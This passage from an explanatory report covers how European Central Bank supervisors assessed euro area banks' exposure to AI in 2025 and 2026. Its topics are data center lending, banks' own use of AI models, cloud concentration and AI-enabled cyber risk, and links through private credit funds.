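| Chip leasing company | 80 | Equipment leasing | No | 100% | 80 |
| Private credit fund | 50 | Investment funds | No | 10% | 5 |
| Total | 435 | | 65 found | | 306 |

The search finds €65 million of the €435 million, or 15%. It misses the construction loan, which is the largest of the seven and the most obviously tied to the data center. The search finds 11% of the amount that depends on the tenant (€35 million of €306 million).

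The last column is only a rough guide. An electricity supplier that loses half its income may default on its whole loan, while a developer that loses a quarter may still repay in full. The €306 million is also not a forecast of losses, because the bank might find another tenant for the building, and the fund's own investors would lose money before the bank did.

Recovering one loan could also make another harder to recover. To repay the construction loan, the bank might want to take over the building and sell it to a company that will bring its own chips. The leasing company would then have to find another place for its chips, and would find it harder to repay its €80 million. The LMA notes that lenders against chips may ask for "step-in rights", which let them take over a failing company's contracts and keep the income coming, but here the bank would be negotiating those rights partly with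 itself, because it also lent against the building.

A search that added the industry codes for property rental, construction, electricity, leasing and investment funds would find all seven borrowers, but also many landlords, builders and power companies with no connection to AI.

The bank would do better to start with the contracts behind the construction loan. Lenders usually take security over a project's important contracts, including those with its customers, so the loan file should include the names of the tenant and the builder, and probably the electricity supplier. The bank can then check whether it has lent to any of them. To find the link through the fund, it would need a list of the fund's loans. A bank that had lent only to the electricity supplier would not have the construction file and would have to ask the supplier who buys its power.

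## 2025 and 2026: workshops on generative AI, and checks on cloud and cyber risk

The Bloomberg story about data center loans also reported that the ECB was holding workshops to learn how banks use AI themselves. A bank that relies on AI can lose money because a model misjudges borrowers, a supplier's computers stop working or criminals use AI to break into its systems. These risks differ from the risk of lending to a data center, where the bank loses money if AI earns too little.

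The ECB had announced the workshops in its plan for 2026–28. They cover generative AI's effect on banks' business models, how banks govern its use and manage its risks, and its benefits and dangers. Patrick Montagner, a member of the Supervisory Board, argued in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* (2026) that the greatest risk to European banks might be "the innovations they fail to pursue". Supervisors have a practical reason to care about the benefits, because a bank that falls behind its competitors earns less, and profits are a bank's first protection against loan losses.

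The ECB's most detailed published findings come from an earlier round of workshops, in 2025, on credit scoring and fraud detection.

### What 13 banks told supervisors

Between May and August 2025, supervisors met 13 banks from nine countries for three to four hours each. They chose banks that already used AI for at least one of the two tasks and sent them questions in advance. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) presents the answers as the banks' own accounts, not as a supervisory assessment, and supervisors did not follow up with findings or measures for individual banks. This approach may have encouraged banks to speak openly, but it also left their answers untested. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) warned against applying the results to all banks.

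For credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, the banks mostly used models built from decision trees. A single tree sorts applicants through a series of questions, such as whether their income is at least three times the loan payment, and a model may combine the results of hundreds of trees. The banks said these models were more accurate than their older ones, though many kept using both. For most loans, staff made the decision with the help of the model's estimate, but some banks automated decisions on small consumer loans.

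In fraud detection, the models checked transactions as they happened and sent alerts to investigators. Banks reported fewer false alarms and smaller losses. However, they struggled to put a value on the benefits of AI, a weakness inspectors had repeatedly found in banks' other digital projects.

None of the 13 banks used generative AI for either task. For credit scoring, their reasons were the cost, the development time and doubts about whether they could trust it. The 2025 workshops therefore provide little evidence about generative AI, which the ECB chose to examine in 2026.

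Nine of the banks managed the risks of AI entirely within their existing risk departments. About half of the 13 had introduced a policy or committee specifically for AI. The ECB noted that the effectiveness of these arrangements had not yet been measured. No bank let a model keep learning once it was in use, so the model that made decisions was the one that staff had tested.

Human oversight varied more. All the banks kept people involved in fraud detection, even if only to handle complaints afterwards. In credit scoring, one bank reported no human involvement, and at some others people only explained decisions to customers who asked. A promise to keep a "human in the loop" therefore means little unless the bank specifies when that person can change the outcome.

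### More than 90% of banks, but for what?

In May 2024 the ECB described European financial companies' use of AI as "in the early stages", according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). By early 2026, more than 85% of significant banks were using AI, according to KPMG's *Innovation drive*. Buch said in a speech on 22 September 2026, published as the ECB's *Digital innovation* (2026), that the share was above 90% and that 85% of supervised banks used generative AI.

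These figures count the banks that use AI, so a bank whose lawyers use a chatbot to summarize contracts counts the same as one whose models approve thousands of loans a day. They do not show what share of a bank's decisions involve AI, how many employees use it or what would happen if it stopped working.

The 2025 workshops allow a rough estimate for two important uses. Ten of the participants used AI for credit scoring, and they made up about 67% of all significant banks that reported doing so in regular operation. That implies about 15 banks. Another calculation of the same kind gives about 38 banks for fraud detection, since the ten participants that used AI for it were about 26% of the total. With 110 significant banks reporting data for 2024, the shares are:

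credit scoring: 15 ÷ 110 ≈ 14%

fraud detection: 38 ÷ 110 ≈ 35%

Both shares have probably risen since, but they suggest that many of the banks in Buch's 90% use AI for neither task, or were only testing it when they reported.

Much of the recent growth has been in other work, such as document analysis and customer service, which the ECB mentioned in its November 2026 overview for finance ministers. The consulting firm iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), drawing on a speech by Machado of the Supervisory Board, adds legal analysis and the running of banks' computer systems. At the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, a tool called GAIVA summarizes conversations with clients for the analysts who look for money laundering, according to the bank's *How AI helps us create long-term value*.

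A tool like this can influence the final decision even though it does not make it. Suppose a bank asks a generative AI model to list every clause in a data center lease that would let the tenant leave early. The model misses one that applies if the grid connection is more than six months late. The loan officer reads only the list and therefore underestimates the probability of default (PD). The bank would probably record this use of AI as document analysis, although the mistake affected a credit decision.

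Adoption also differs between firms. An industry speaker quoted in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) said in March 2026 that AI was starting to change core activities and senior managers' decisions, but that its use remained uneven. An average across all banks would obscure the few that depend on AI most, which supervisors have the most reason to examine.

### Models that are hard to explain or check

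A traditional credit score adds up points for a few characteristics, such as income and past missed payments, so anyone with the scorecard can see why an applicant failed. When a model combines hundreds of decision trees, no short list of rules describes what it does. A large generative model is even harder to explain, because its answer depends on billions of numbers set during training.

Banks use explainability tools to estimate how much each piece of information affected a model's result. In a simplified example, a model estimates a borrower's probability of default (PD) at 2.0%. When staff replace the borrower's low income with an average one and change nothing else, the PD falls to 1.4%, so the low income appears to account for 0.6 percentage points. But if income and employment history usually change together, the altered borrower may be unlike anyone in the model's training data,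 and the 0.6 points may be misleading. The exercise also does not show that the original 2.0% was correct.

Six banks in the workshops called their credit scoring models fully explainable, and three called theirs partly explainable. These counts are hard to interpret because the banks had no common definition of "explainable". Some banks could name the factors behind a result but not describe in detail how the model reached it. Singh and colleagues reported that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models worked.

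This matters to a supervisor because a model's estimates can affect how much a bank lends, what interest it charges and how large its provisions are. A model trained on years with few defaults may perform well in every test and still fail in a recession. Staff who do not know which patterns it relies on will find it harder to predict when it will stop working. Bad data adds to the problem, and only a few of the 13 banks said they had adapted their data quality standards to AI and applied them effectively to their AI models.

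Generative AI can also give different answers to the same question, and can state something false as fluently as something true. A bank that rents a model usually cannot inspect its training data, and the supplier may replace the model with a version that behaves differently from the one the bank tested. According to KPMG, Montagner warned that generative AI in particular needs continual monitoring and strong oversight.

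### The same suppliers and the same mistakes

The ECB addressed the risk to the whole financial system in its November 2026 Financial Stability Review. One of the special features, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, examined the use of AI by banks and asset managers. It found that firms could be exposed to the same risks even if they used AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Two banks might use the same model, one to read contracts and the other to answer customers, and both would have a problem if the model's supplier failed.

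A bank may not notice that its suppliers depend on the same cloud provider and AI model developer. For example, it might buy fraud detection from one software company and a customer service tool from another, while both companies run their products on the same cloud network and rent the same AI model.

Most banks in the workshops had developed their own models for credit scoring and fraud detection but often ran them on an outside company's cloud. A bank with its own model avoids copying a competitor's errors, but an outage at a cloud provider they share can still affect both. Generative AI weakens the protection against shared errors, because few banks could afford to build a leading model themselves. Three banks had not assessed how far their credit scoring depended on outside providers, and two had not done so for fraud detection.

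Shared models can also lead banks to make the same mistake at the same time. In a hypothetical group of ten banks, each bank's credit model has a 5% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. If the banks built their models independently, the chance that at least five are flawed in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use the same model, they all have a flawed model in one year out of 20. The average number of banks with a flawed model is 0.5 per year in both cases, but with a shared model, all ten may be lending too much to the same kind of borrower, and they may all have to cut back at once.

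Real models fall between these extremes. Banks that build their own may still buy the same data and learn from the same past recessions, while banks that share a model may use it differently. A supplier that finds an error in a shared model can also correct it for every bank, but this helps only if someone notices the error before the banks act on it.

Asset managers could amplify a fall in prices in a similar way. The ECB had already warned in 2024 of herding, where many investors make the same trades. If their models produce similar signals from the same news, they may all try to sell the same bonds on the same day, when few buyers are left.

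Growing automation would give people fewer chances to catch such errors. The feature cited Anthropic data showing that automation accounted for 39% of task-oriented conversations on Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% that January. The data cover only one company's users, most of whom probably do not work at banks, so the figures indicate a general trend at best. The ECB called for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers and changes to market safeguards. It also considered how AI might affect the companies to which banks lend.

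### If a cloud provider or data center fails

Suppose a bank runs its mobile app, fraud detection and credit scoring on one provider's cloud, and the data center it uses loses power. The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of those systems in another of the provider's data centers. That would work after a fire or a local power cut, but it might not if a faulty update disabled the provider's services everywhere.

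The bank could then move to a second provider or to its own computers. Preparing for this costs much more, because software built for one cloud often needs changes before it can run on another. If many banks moved at once, the second provider might not have enough capacity, especially if they all needed the specialized chips that run AI.

As a last resort, a bank can do without the system, for example by not accepting loan applications for a day or by going back to an older credit score. Fraud detection is harder to suspend, because the bank must then either delay payments or let through some that it would normally have stopped. A sensible plan therefore sets a different limit for how long each activity can go without the system.

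The workshops showed that many banks still ran older credit models alongside the new ones, so they had a fallback. But few had explicit procedures for an AI failure, and the older models will stop being a useful backup once banks no longer maintain them. Some banks had gone further, for instance by using models from separate providers so that one could take over from another.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes much of this planning compulsory. A bank must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and identify those that support critical or important functions. Before signing such a contract, it must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies too heavily on that supplier. It needs an exit plan, backups and a tested plan for operating during a disruption. It must report major incidents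 to its supervisor, and it remains responsible for work it has outsourced.

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system. In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data center operator Equinix. They can request information from these companies, inspect them and make recommendations. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, a bank's own supervisor can, as a last resort, order the bank to stop using the service. This is hard to do when suddenly losing the service would stop the bank from operating.

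The first list included no company whose main business is developing AI models. Banks often use such models through the large cloud companies, so the authorities have some indirect view of the models, but a cloud company may not be able to explain or correct a model that another firm built.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is harder to fix with a backup plan. In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned that the concentration of leading AI providers overseas exposed the EU to geopolitical risks, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. A bank that divides its work between two American companies is safer if one has an outage, but not if a political dispute restricts access to both. Some banks in the 2025 workshops used a model from an EU company, but it may have been less capable, since the ECB found in November 2026 that European models were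 improving more slowly than American and Chinese ones.

This dependence can also overlap with a bank's lending. A cloud company may rent a data center that the bank has financed while also running the bank's computer systems. If the company got into serious financial trouble, the bank could face a loan loss and a disrupted service at the same time. The largest cloud companies are profitable enough to make this unlikely, but the younger ones that specialize in AI are less financially secure. The bank's credit and technology departments may each know about only one of its two links to the company.

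### The request for plans on AI and cyber risk

In a letter to the chief executives of all significant banks on 7 July 2026, Buch warned that new AI models can find weaknesses in software and produce ways to exploit them much faster than before (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The risk was not entirely new in her view, since banks had always had to fix weaknesses before attackers used them, but they would now have less time to do so, a change she expected to last.

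Buch asked each bank to send its joint supervisory team an action plan by 31 October 2026, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. In the short term, banks were to concentrate on:

- protecting the systems that outsiders can reach through the internet
- installing security fixes, or patches, faster and in greater numbers
- detecting intruders sooner, with the help of AI where suitable
- checking that their technology suppliers could keep up

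Over the longer term, she wanted banks to replace outdated systems and improve how they recover from an attack. She suggested exercises that simulate several kinds of crisis, including the loss of a cloud service. The annex advised banks to assume that attackers will sometimes get past their outer defenses and to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

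Staffing and budgets matter so much in these plans because patches may arrive faster than a bank can install them. For example, a bank that can install 1,200 patches a month can keep up if 1,000 arrive. If AI helps software makers find weaknesses faster and 3,000 patches arrive each month, the backlog grows by 1,800 a month. The bank can hire more people, automate some of the work or fix the most exposed systems first, but it cannot skip its usual tests, because a faulty patch can stop a payment system just as an attack can.

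In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect. Buch worded the letter as a request and did not threaten penalties. But she based it on DORA, which is binding, and addressed it to every significant bank, whereas the questions about data center loans went to only a few.

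To give banks time for the extra work, the ECB also postponed its yearly questionnaire on their computer risks from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to inspections and other demands case by case. It did not relax its demands in the areas most important to the plans. Buch told banks to promptly address relevant weaknesses that supervisors had already found, some of them in a 2024 test of how banks would recover from a cyberattack.

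By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans. It intended to compare them and share good practices with the industry. The comparison may show which banks have underestimated the work, but a plan makes a bank safer only if the bank carries it out.

### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

AI can help a bank find weaknesses in its own software before criminals do. In the bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (20 July 2026), economists at the BIS concluded that AI strengthens both attack and defense but that the costs may favor attackers. A bank has to find and fix as many weaknesses as it can without interrupting its business, while an attacker needs to find only one that works.

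*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), another special feature in the November Review, by Jonas Wendelborn and three ECB colleagues, reached a similar conclusion, at least for the near term. Cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reported that banks may have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on their use and make decisions more slowly.

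The feature used Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how quickly such abilities spread. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 but restricted access at first. Within four months, Chinese models had matched its performance on simpler cybersecurity tasks. Many Chinese models are cheap, and anyone can download and modify them. Restricting access to a model may therefore give banks only a few months to prepare. However, only the most advanced models succeeded on harder tasks, so restrictions may give banks longer to prepare for the most dangerous attacks.

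Test results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often criminals use them. Wendelborn and colleagues also examined records of real attacks, but the database they used covers only publicly reported incidents that were political or affected critical infrastructure, so it leaves out many ransomware attacks. Its compilers also began including more kinds of incident in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase in recorded incidents.

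European authorities treated the danger as pressing even without a clear count of attacks. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). On 3 December, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on large technology companies' poor patching. A bank can install a patch only after the software's maker has produced one, so even a well-run bank depends on its suppliers.

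### The 2026 findings on banks' computer systems

The ECB published the results of the 2026 SREP on 19 November. The review covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). The next day, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that 92% of banks had deficiencies and nearly three-quarters had poor scores. Out of 108 banks, that would be about 99 and 80.

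The 92% figure comes from press accounts of the results, and it covers more than cybersecurity. The Italian website Finanza.com, in *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026), described it as the share of banks with shortcomings in digital security, the management of outside suppliers or controls on computer systems. It could therefore include a bank with one incomplete list of suppliers as well as a bank with serious gaps in its defenses. The share of banks with poor scores is probably a better guide to how many have substantial problems, because supervisors base a score on their overall judgment of a risk.

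Neither figure measures the risks of AI directly. Banks had outdated systems and poorly monitored suppliers long before generative AI, although AI makes these weaknesses more dangerous. The figures also provide little information about the action plans, which were not due until the end of October, by which time the yearly review was normally complete.

The ECB kept capital requirements "broadly stable" for 2027, according to the title of its press release (ECB, 2026), rather than responding with a general increase. Extra capital can absorb the cost of an outage or a theft, but it does not repair a computer system. Supervisors can instead require a bank to fix a specific weakness by a deadline. Finanza.com reported that the ECB wanted banks to invest in security continuously over several years.

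## February to June 2026: banks' links to private credit

A bank that has never lent to an AI firm or a data center can still lose money when one fails if it does business with funds that have. In the first half of 2026, the ECB published two attempts to measure such links, and its supervisors questioned a growing number of banks about private credit. Both publications found little immediate danger to euro area banks, but one put the banks' lending to private credit funds at €4 billion and the other at €62.5 billion.

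### How an AI loss reaches a bank

Banks lend to private credit funds, to the funds' investors and to the companies the funds finance, according to *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area financial stability* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's May 2026 Financial Stability Review. Debt can therefore build up at several levels, even if no single borrower appears to have too much debt.

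**Loans to funds.** A hypothetical fund has €1 billion from its investors, a €400 million loan from a bank and an unused €200 million credit line from the same bank. It has lent out €1.3 billion, including €300 million to AI data centers, and keeps the other €100 million on deposit at the bank. Demand for AI computing then slumps, the data centers default and the fund recovers half of what they owe. The fund loses €150 million, but the bank loses nothing, because the fund has to repay the bank before its own investors. At the start, the fund's assets would have had to lose 71% of their value before the bank lost any money.

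**Credit lines and deposits.** The fund's investors become worried and ask for €300 million back. To pay them, the fund withdraws its €100 million deposit and draws its whole credit line. It now owes the bank €600 million, and its investors' stake has shrunk to €550 million. The bank would lose money if the fund's loans fell in value by a further 48%. The bank has had to provide €300 million in cash and has increased its lending to the fund by half, although the fund is now weaker.

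Whether this happens depends on the type of fund. Traditional private credit funds do not let investors withdraw before the fund closes. "Semi-liquid" funds do, usually every quarter, and from the beginning of 2026 investors in American ones asked to withdraw large sums. Some funds paid in full, while others capped withdrawals at a share of their assets, as their contracts allowed, which protects the bank but leaves investors waiting for the rest of their money.

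**Shared borrowers.** A bank and a fund may lend to the same company without knowing it. Suppose a packaging manufacturer with no ties to AI owes the bank €30 million and the fund €50 million. The fund has lost money on data centers and cannot afford to renew its loan. Unless another lender steps in, the manufacturer may default on both loans. Cera and colleagues found that euro area companies financed by private credit had become less able to pay interest out of their operating cash flow in recent years, while those that relied on bank loans had not. Companies that borrow from both may therefore be weaker than a bank's other borrowers.

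Private loans are hard to sell quickly, so investors who need cash sell bonds and shares instead. This lowers prices, and banks that own the same securities lose money. Banks also accept securities as collateral from hedge funds. When the collateral loses value, they demand more collateral or cash (a margin call). A hedge fund that cannot meet the call has to sell securities, which lowers prices further. This could happen after a slump in AI shares even if no data center had defaulted.

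In May 2026, HSBC reported an unexpected $400 million loss linked to the collapse of Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender, according to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks' Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026).

### The joint study of February 2026

The ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published *Financial stability risks from linkages between banks and the non-bank financial intermediation sector* (2026) on 12 February. Its writers came from the ECB, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities and national authorities in 12 countries. They combined banks' supervisory reports with AnaCredit and with records of securities holdings, derivatives and repos (short-term loans against securities). They used official registers and commercial lists to identify non-bank borrowers and sort them by type. They also individually reviewed the 1,000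 largest non-bank borrowers outside the euro area, and assumed that any otherwise unidentified non-bank based in the Caribbean was a hedge fund.

Like the November 2025 Review, the study found that euro area banks were net borrowers from non-banks, which provided about 15% of the banks' funding. American banks are net lenders to non-banks. The study therefore identified a loss of funding as the main danger for European banks.

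Non-banks had €1.8 trillion on deposit at significant banks in June 2025, or 12.9% of all deposits. Banks that specialize in managing or safeguarding investors' assets got half of their deposits from non-banks, and investment banks about 30%. In *Systemic risks in linkages between banks and the non-bank financial sector*, Bochmann, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2025) had warned that non-banks could withdraw these deposits quickly and that they would be hard to replace. However, the joint study found that non-bank deposits had tended to grow in past crises, including March 2020, because worried funds hold more cash. This may not help banks that need cash because they rely on repos and other short-term debt, since funds tend to deposit it at other banks.

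The study identified €1.66 trillion of bank credit to non-banks, although much of this was within banking groups, for instance to a bank's own leasing company. About €432 billion, or 26%, went to types of firm that often invest with borrowed money, such as hedge funds and property funds. Much of this was lending against securities. Banks' total lending against securities to non-banks had more than doubled in four years, and five banks provided about 80% of it. The collateral was usually government bonds, so the immediate risk of loss was low.

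Banks' unused credit lines to non-banks totaled about €33 billion, or 2.3% of the credit already on their books. But the share was above 20% at four banks with more than €1 billion of lending to non-banks. Most banks could manage if funds rushed to draw their credit lines, but it would be much harder for those four.

The ECB said in its press release that banks' links to private credit posed no acute risk to financial stability but could make a crisis worse. It also said that a few very large banks accounted for most of these links.

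### Why the study found so little private credit

The study found only €4 billion of bank lending to private equity and private credit funds. It called this total "far below the figures implied by supervisory intelligence" and left these funds out of its detailed analysis. The study is therefore much better evidence about hedge funds than about the funds that finance data centers.

Several gaps in the data help explain the low figure. AnaCredit does not cover loans that a euro area bank makes through a subsidiary in New York or London, where much of the private credit business takes place. If a fund borrows through a special purpose vehicle, AnaCredit may show only the vehicle, under a broad heading such as "other financial intermediaries". Banks also classify their borrowers themselves, often incorrectly.

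Shared borrowers are even harder to identify. According to the ECB/ESRB study, it may be impossible to tell when a bank and a fund are financing the same private company. If the money passes through a special purpose vehicle, the data may not show the final borrower. These gaps would make it difficult for the ECB to trace a loss from a data center through a fund to a bank, even with every record in AnaCredit.

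Some of the missing information is already in the reports on borrowing and risks that investment funds in the EU file under EU law, but the study's team did not have access to these reports across the euro area. It recommended that authorities share and connect the data they already collect before asking for more. This would place little extra burden on banks and funds, but would not reveal much about funds outside the EU.

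The team also did not run a stress test, because it lacked the staff and expertise. It could describe the links between banks and non-banks, but could not estimate what banks would lose if some non-banks failed.

### Supervisors question more banks

Supervisors can fill some of these gaps by asking banks directly. Bloomberg reported in the spring that the ECB would begin a new round of checks because of growing concern about the quality of private credit loans, according to Newsquawk's *The ECB will begin a new round of checks on banks*. Bloomberg also reported that the checks covered more than 20 banks, up from about a dozen in earlier rounds, and that those with larger exposures would have to report in detail every year (Private Equity Wire's *ECB broadens private credit scrutiny as bank exposures comes under closer review*). Both stories cited unnamed sources. In public, Cera and colleagues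 wrote only that supervisors should keep collecting data and monitor the most exposed banks closely.

According to Private Equity Wire, supervisors wanted to know whether banks could add up their links to funds, to the funds' borrowers and to companies that borrowed from both banks and funds. The joint study had been unable to trace these links. The ECB had raised similar concerns before the selloff of February 2026, in a newsletter in November 2024 and a blog post in June 2025.

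The reported questions concerned private credit in general, and it is unclear whether banks had to say how much of the funds' money went to AI firms or data centers. Some banks could probably find out, because a bank that lends against a fund's loans usually receives a list of them. A bank that lends against investors' promises to pay more money into the fund has less reason to ask for a list, because it expects repayment from the investors.

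Yearly reports will show whether a bank's exposure is growing, but may be out of date in a crisis. The hypothetical fund above could draw its credit line and empty its account within one quarter. Supervisors would then have to call the bank and ask for new figures.

### The stress exercise of May 2026

The ECB published its May 2026 Review while markets were adjusting to the war in the Middle East, which had disrupted energy supplies. It described private markets as "not a systemic concern for the euro area" but thought trouble could spread from the United States. It also warned that bad news from a single large American technology company could increasingly affect bond and private markets as well as share prices.

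Cera and colleagues tested what a severe shock to private credit around the world would do to euro area banks, insurers and pension funds. They built up the shock in three stages:

1. Borrowers default on private credit loans. Software companies do so at a much higher rate than others, because AI threatens their business.
2. Software companies also default on high-yield bonds and on leveraged loans, which banks arrange for heavily indebted companies and sell to investors.
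3. Investors panic. Share prices fall by 30% and high-yield bonds lose 25% of their value, as people withdraw money from bond funds and semi-liquid private credit funds.

The first stage covers direct losses on private credit. The third covers second-round losses, which come from the market's reaction. For ordinary private credit, Cera and colleagues assumed that 10% of loans defaulted and that lenders lost half of the money. For software companies, they assumed that 30% defaulted and lenders lost 80%. Before any protection for senior lenders, the losses are:

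ordinary private credit: 10% × 50% = 5%

software: 30% × 80% = 24%

The table shows how much each group had at stake and how it fared in the exercise.

| Institutions | Private credit exposure | Share of total assets | Losses after all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | €62.5 billion | 0.2% | At most 1.3% of equity |
| Insurers | €211 billion | 2.3% | Largest in euros |
| Pension funds | €52 billion | 1.4% | Largest relative to total assets |
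| Investment funds | Not covered | Not covered | Not reported |

Banks lost little because they had lent relatively small amounts and would be repaid before the funds' investors. Insurers had lent more and had a weaker claim to repayment. They and the pension funds also owned many shares, which caused much of their loss in the third stage. Cera and colleagues charted both groups' losses but did not state the amounts in the text. The banks' €62.5 billion exposure to private credit is unrelated to the ECB's later estimate of about €62 billion in commitments to AI-related companies.

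The third stage did by far the most damage. Cera and colleagues thought most insurers and pension funds could cope, because they invest for decades and do not face sudden runs. Insurers also bear only part of their losses. The rest falls on customers, such as people saving for retirement through policies whose value depends on the investments behind them.

Investment funds matter in the exercise mainly because they sell assets to raise cash, which drives prices down. If an insurer or pension fund owned shares or high-yield bonds through an investment fund, Cera and colleagues counted the loss as the insurer's or pension fund's own. The exercise does not cover the losses of households and other investors in the same funds.

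For banks too, much of the loss seems to have come from outside private credit. Their €62.5 billion of private credit is 2.5% of their equity, so a loss of 1.3% of equity is about €32 billion. Even if all that credit had gone to software companies and the banks had no priority over the funds' investors, they would have lost 24% of it, or €15 billion. If the total loss reached the 1.3% limit, more than half of it must therefore have come from leveraged loans, bonds and shares.

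### A shock to software, not to data centers

The exercise tested the scenario feared in the February selloff, in which AI takes software companies' customers. It included no separate shock for data centers, so a private loan to a data center would normally lose 5% in the first stage, compared with 24% for a loan to a software company. In an AI slump, data centers might suffer the larger losses, and some software companies might benefit.

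The exercise may also leave out some data center loans. For insurers and pension funds, Cera and colleagues excluded private credit related to real estate, which could include loans for new data centers.

The exercise also assumes that investment-grade bond prices stay constant, which is probably more favorable to banks and insurers than an AI slump would be. This is reasonable for a crisis among small and medium-sized software companies, which rarely sell such bonds. But hyperscalers have sold a great many of them to pay for data centers. If investors lost faith in AI, these bonds would probably lose value too, and insurers and pension funds are natural buyers of them.

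In a separate discussion of AI investment, Cera and colleagues cited market estimates that AI data centers would need $3 trillion over the next few years and that private credit might provide up to 30% of it, or $900 billion. For comparison, the entire American private credit market was about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, and the BIS economists had projected $300–600 billion in private credit loans to AI companies for 2030. Cera and colleagues wrote that private credit could become a more important source of losses for euro area institutions if exposures grew quickly and AI then earned less than expected.

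Large investors worldwide had promised private credit funds about €508 billion that the funds had not yet invested. This money can keep lending going if new money dries up, but Cera and colleagues warned that it might also tempt fund managers to accept weaker borrowers. Data center developers who need billions quickly would give managers many opportunities to make such loans.

Cera and colleagues also compared private credit with American subprime mortgages, the risky home loans behind the financial crisis of 2008. The two markets were similar in dollar size, but subprime mortgages equaled 10.9% of American economic output in 2006 and private credit 4.7% in 2024. Private credit funds also borrow less and usually cannot suffer a run. These differences support the finding that private credit was not a threat to the euro area in 2026. They are less reassuring about AI lending, because it could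 make the market much larger within a few years.

### How far to trust the finding of limited losses

The €62.5 billion figure covers 12 banks and dates from 2024, before much of the borrowing for AI. It includes only money that funds had already borrowed, not the credit lines they might draw in a crisis. The later round of checks, with more than 20 banks, should give a more complete figure.

Other estimates are hard to compare with it. In June 2026, European banks' own disclosures added up to €120 billion, according to *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure* (Walker, 2026). This total includes British banks such as Barclays, which the ECB does not supervise, and Walker noted that reporting gaps made comparisons difficult. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put banks' exposure at less than 0.5% of their total assets,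 Insurance Journal reported. The size of the euro area's private credit market also depends on the definition. Funds managed from the euro area had about €100 billion in 2025, but funds legally based in Luxembourg alone had €365 billion at the end of 2022.

Still, the main result would hold unless banks have lent private credit far more than the €62.5 billion that supervisors found. Direct losses would reach 10% of banks' equity, or about €250 billion, only if banks had lent about €1 trillion, roughly 17 times that amount. This assumes the 24% loss rate for software and no priority for banks in repayment. The loan register was off by almost as large a factor, since it found only €4 billion. But supervisors got their figure by asking banks, which makes an error of that size much less likely.

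Cera and colleagues found that a small number of large institutions held most of the exposure, so an average for all banks is less informative about any one of them. If a bank with €40 billion of equity had €12 billion in private credit, a 24% loss would cost it €2.9 billion, or 7% of its equity. The bank would survive, but it might cut lending to other funds and companies, some of which might then default on loans from other banks.

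The exercise also measures only banks' potential losses on their assets. It does not cover synthetic risk transfers, in which private credit funds may invest. It also does not test whether banks could replace the deposits and other short-term funding that non-banks might withdraw, which the ECB/ESRB study described as the main risk. A bank could complete all three stages with ample capital and still run short of cash, particularly in dollars, because banks keep most of their cash and easily sold assets in euros.

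## Autumn 2026: how much banks have lent to AI firms

The spring checks on private credit covered money that reaches AI firms through funds. The main estimate of direct lending is about €62 billion, from the ECB's November 2026 overview for euro area finance ministers. That was 1.2% of everything banks had committed to companies in the second quarter of 2026. From this, the ECB concluded that significant banks played "a relatively minor role" in directly funding the companies that supply AI.

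That is probably right for the banks as a group. But the estimate, which appeared in a footnote, includes many companies that have little to do with AI and leaves out the most typical kind of data center loan. It also excludes the much larger sum that banks have lent to ordinary companies whose business AI may help or harm, which is the subject of an ECB working paper published in October.

### What the €62 billion counts

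The figure comes from AnaCredit, which covers credit to companies above a threshold of €25,000. Loans below that threshold are too small to affect the total much.

The ECB compared AI lending with banks' committed credit, which is everything a bank has promised a borrower, including the drawn credit that the borrower has already taken. If a developer has used €50 million of a €200 million construction loan, the committed amount is €200 million and the drawn amount is €50 million. Committed credit is the better measure for data centers, because the bank will normally have to pay out the rest as the building goes up. Since the €62 billion is committed credit, banks have probably handed over less than that so far.

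To find AI-related borrowers, the ECB selected companies by their code in NACE, the EU's standard classification of industries. The table lists the codes under the ECB's three headings. For each, it gives an invented example of a borrower that would be included despite having no particular connection to AI.

| Code | What it covers | ECB's heading | Example of a borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| J63.11 | Data processing and hosting | Data centers | A host of small firms' websites |
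| C26.1 | Electronic components and circuit boards | Semiconductors | A maker of chips for car brakes |
| C26.2 | Computers and related equipment | Semiconductors | A printer manufacturer |
| G46.51 | Wholesale of computers and software | Semiconductors | A supplier of laptops to schools |
| J58.29 | Software publishing other than games | Software | A publisher of accounting programs |
| J62.01 | Computer programming | Software | A developer of hotel booking systems |
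| J62.02 | Computer consultancy | Software | An adviser on office networks |
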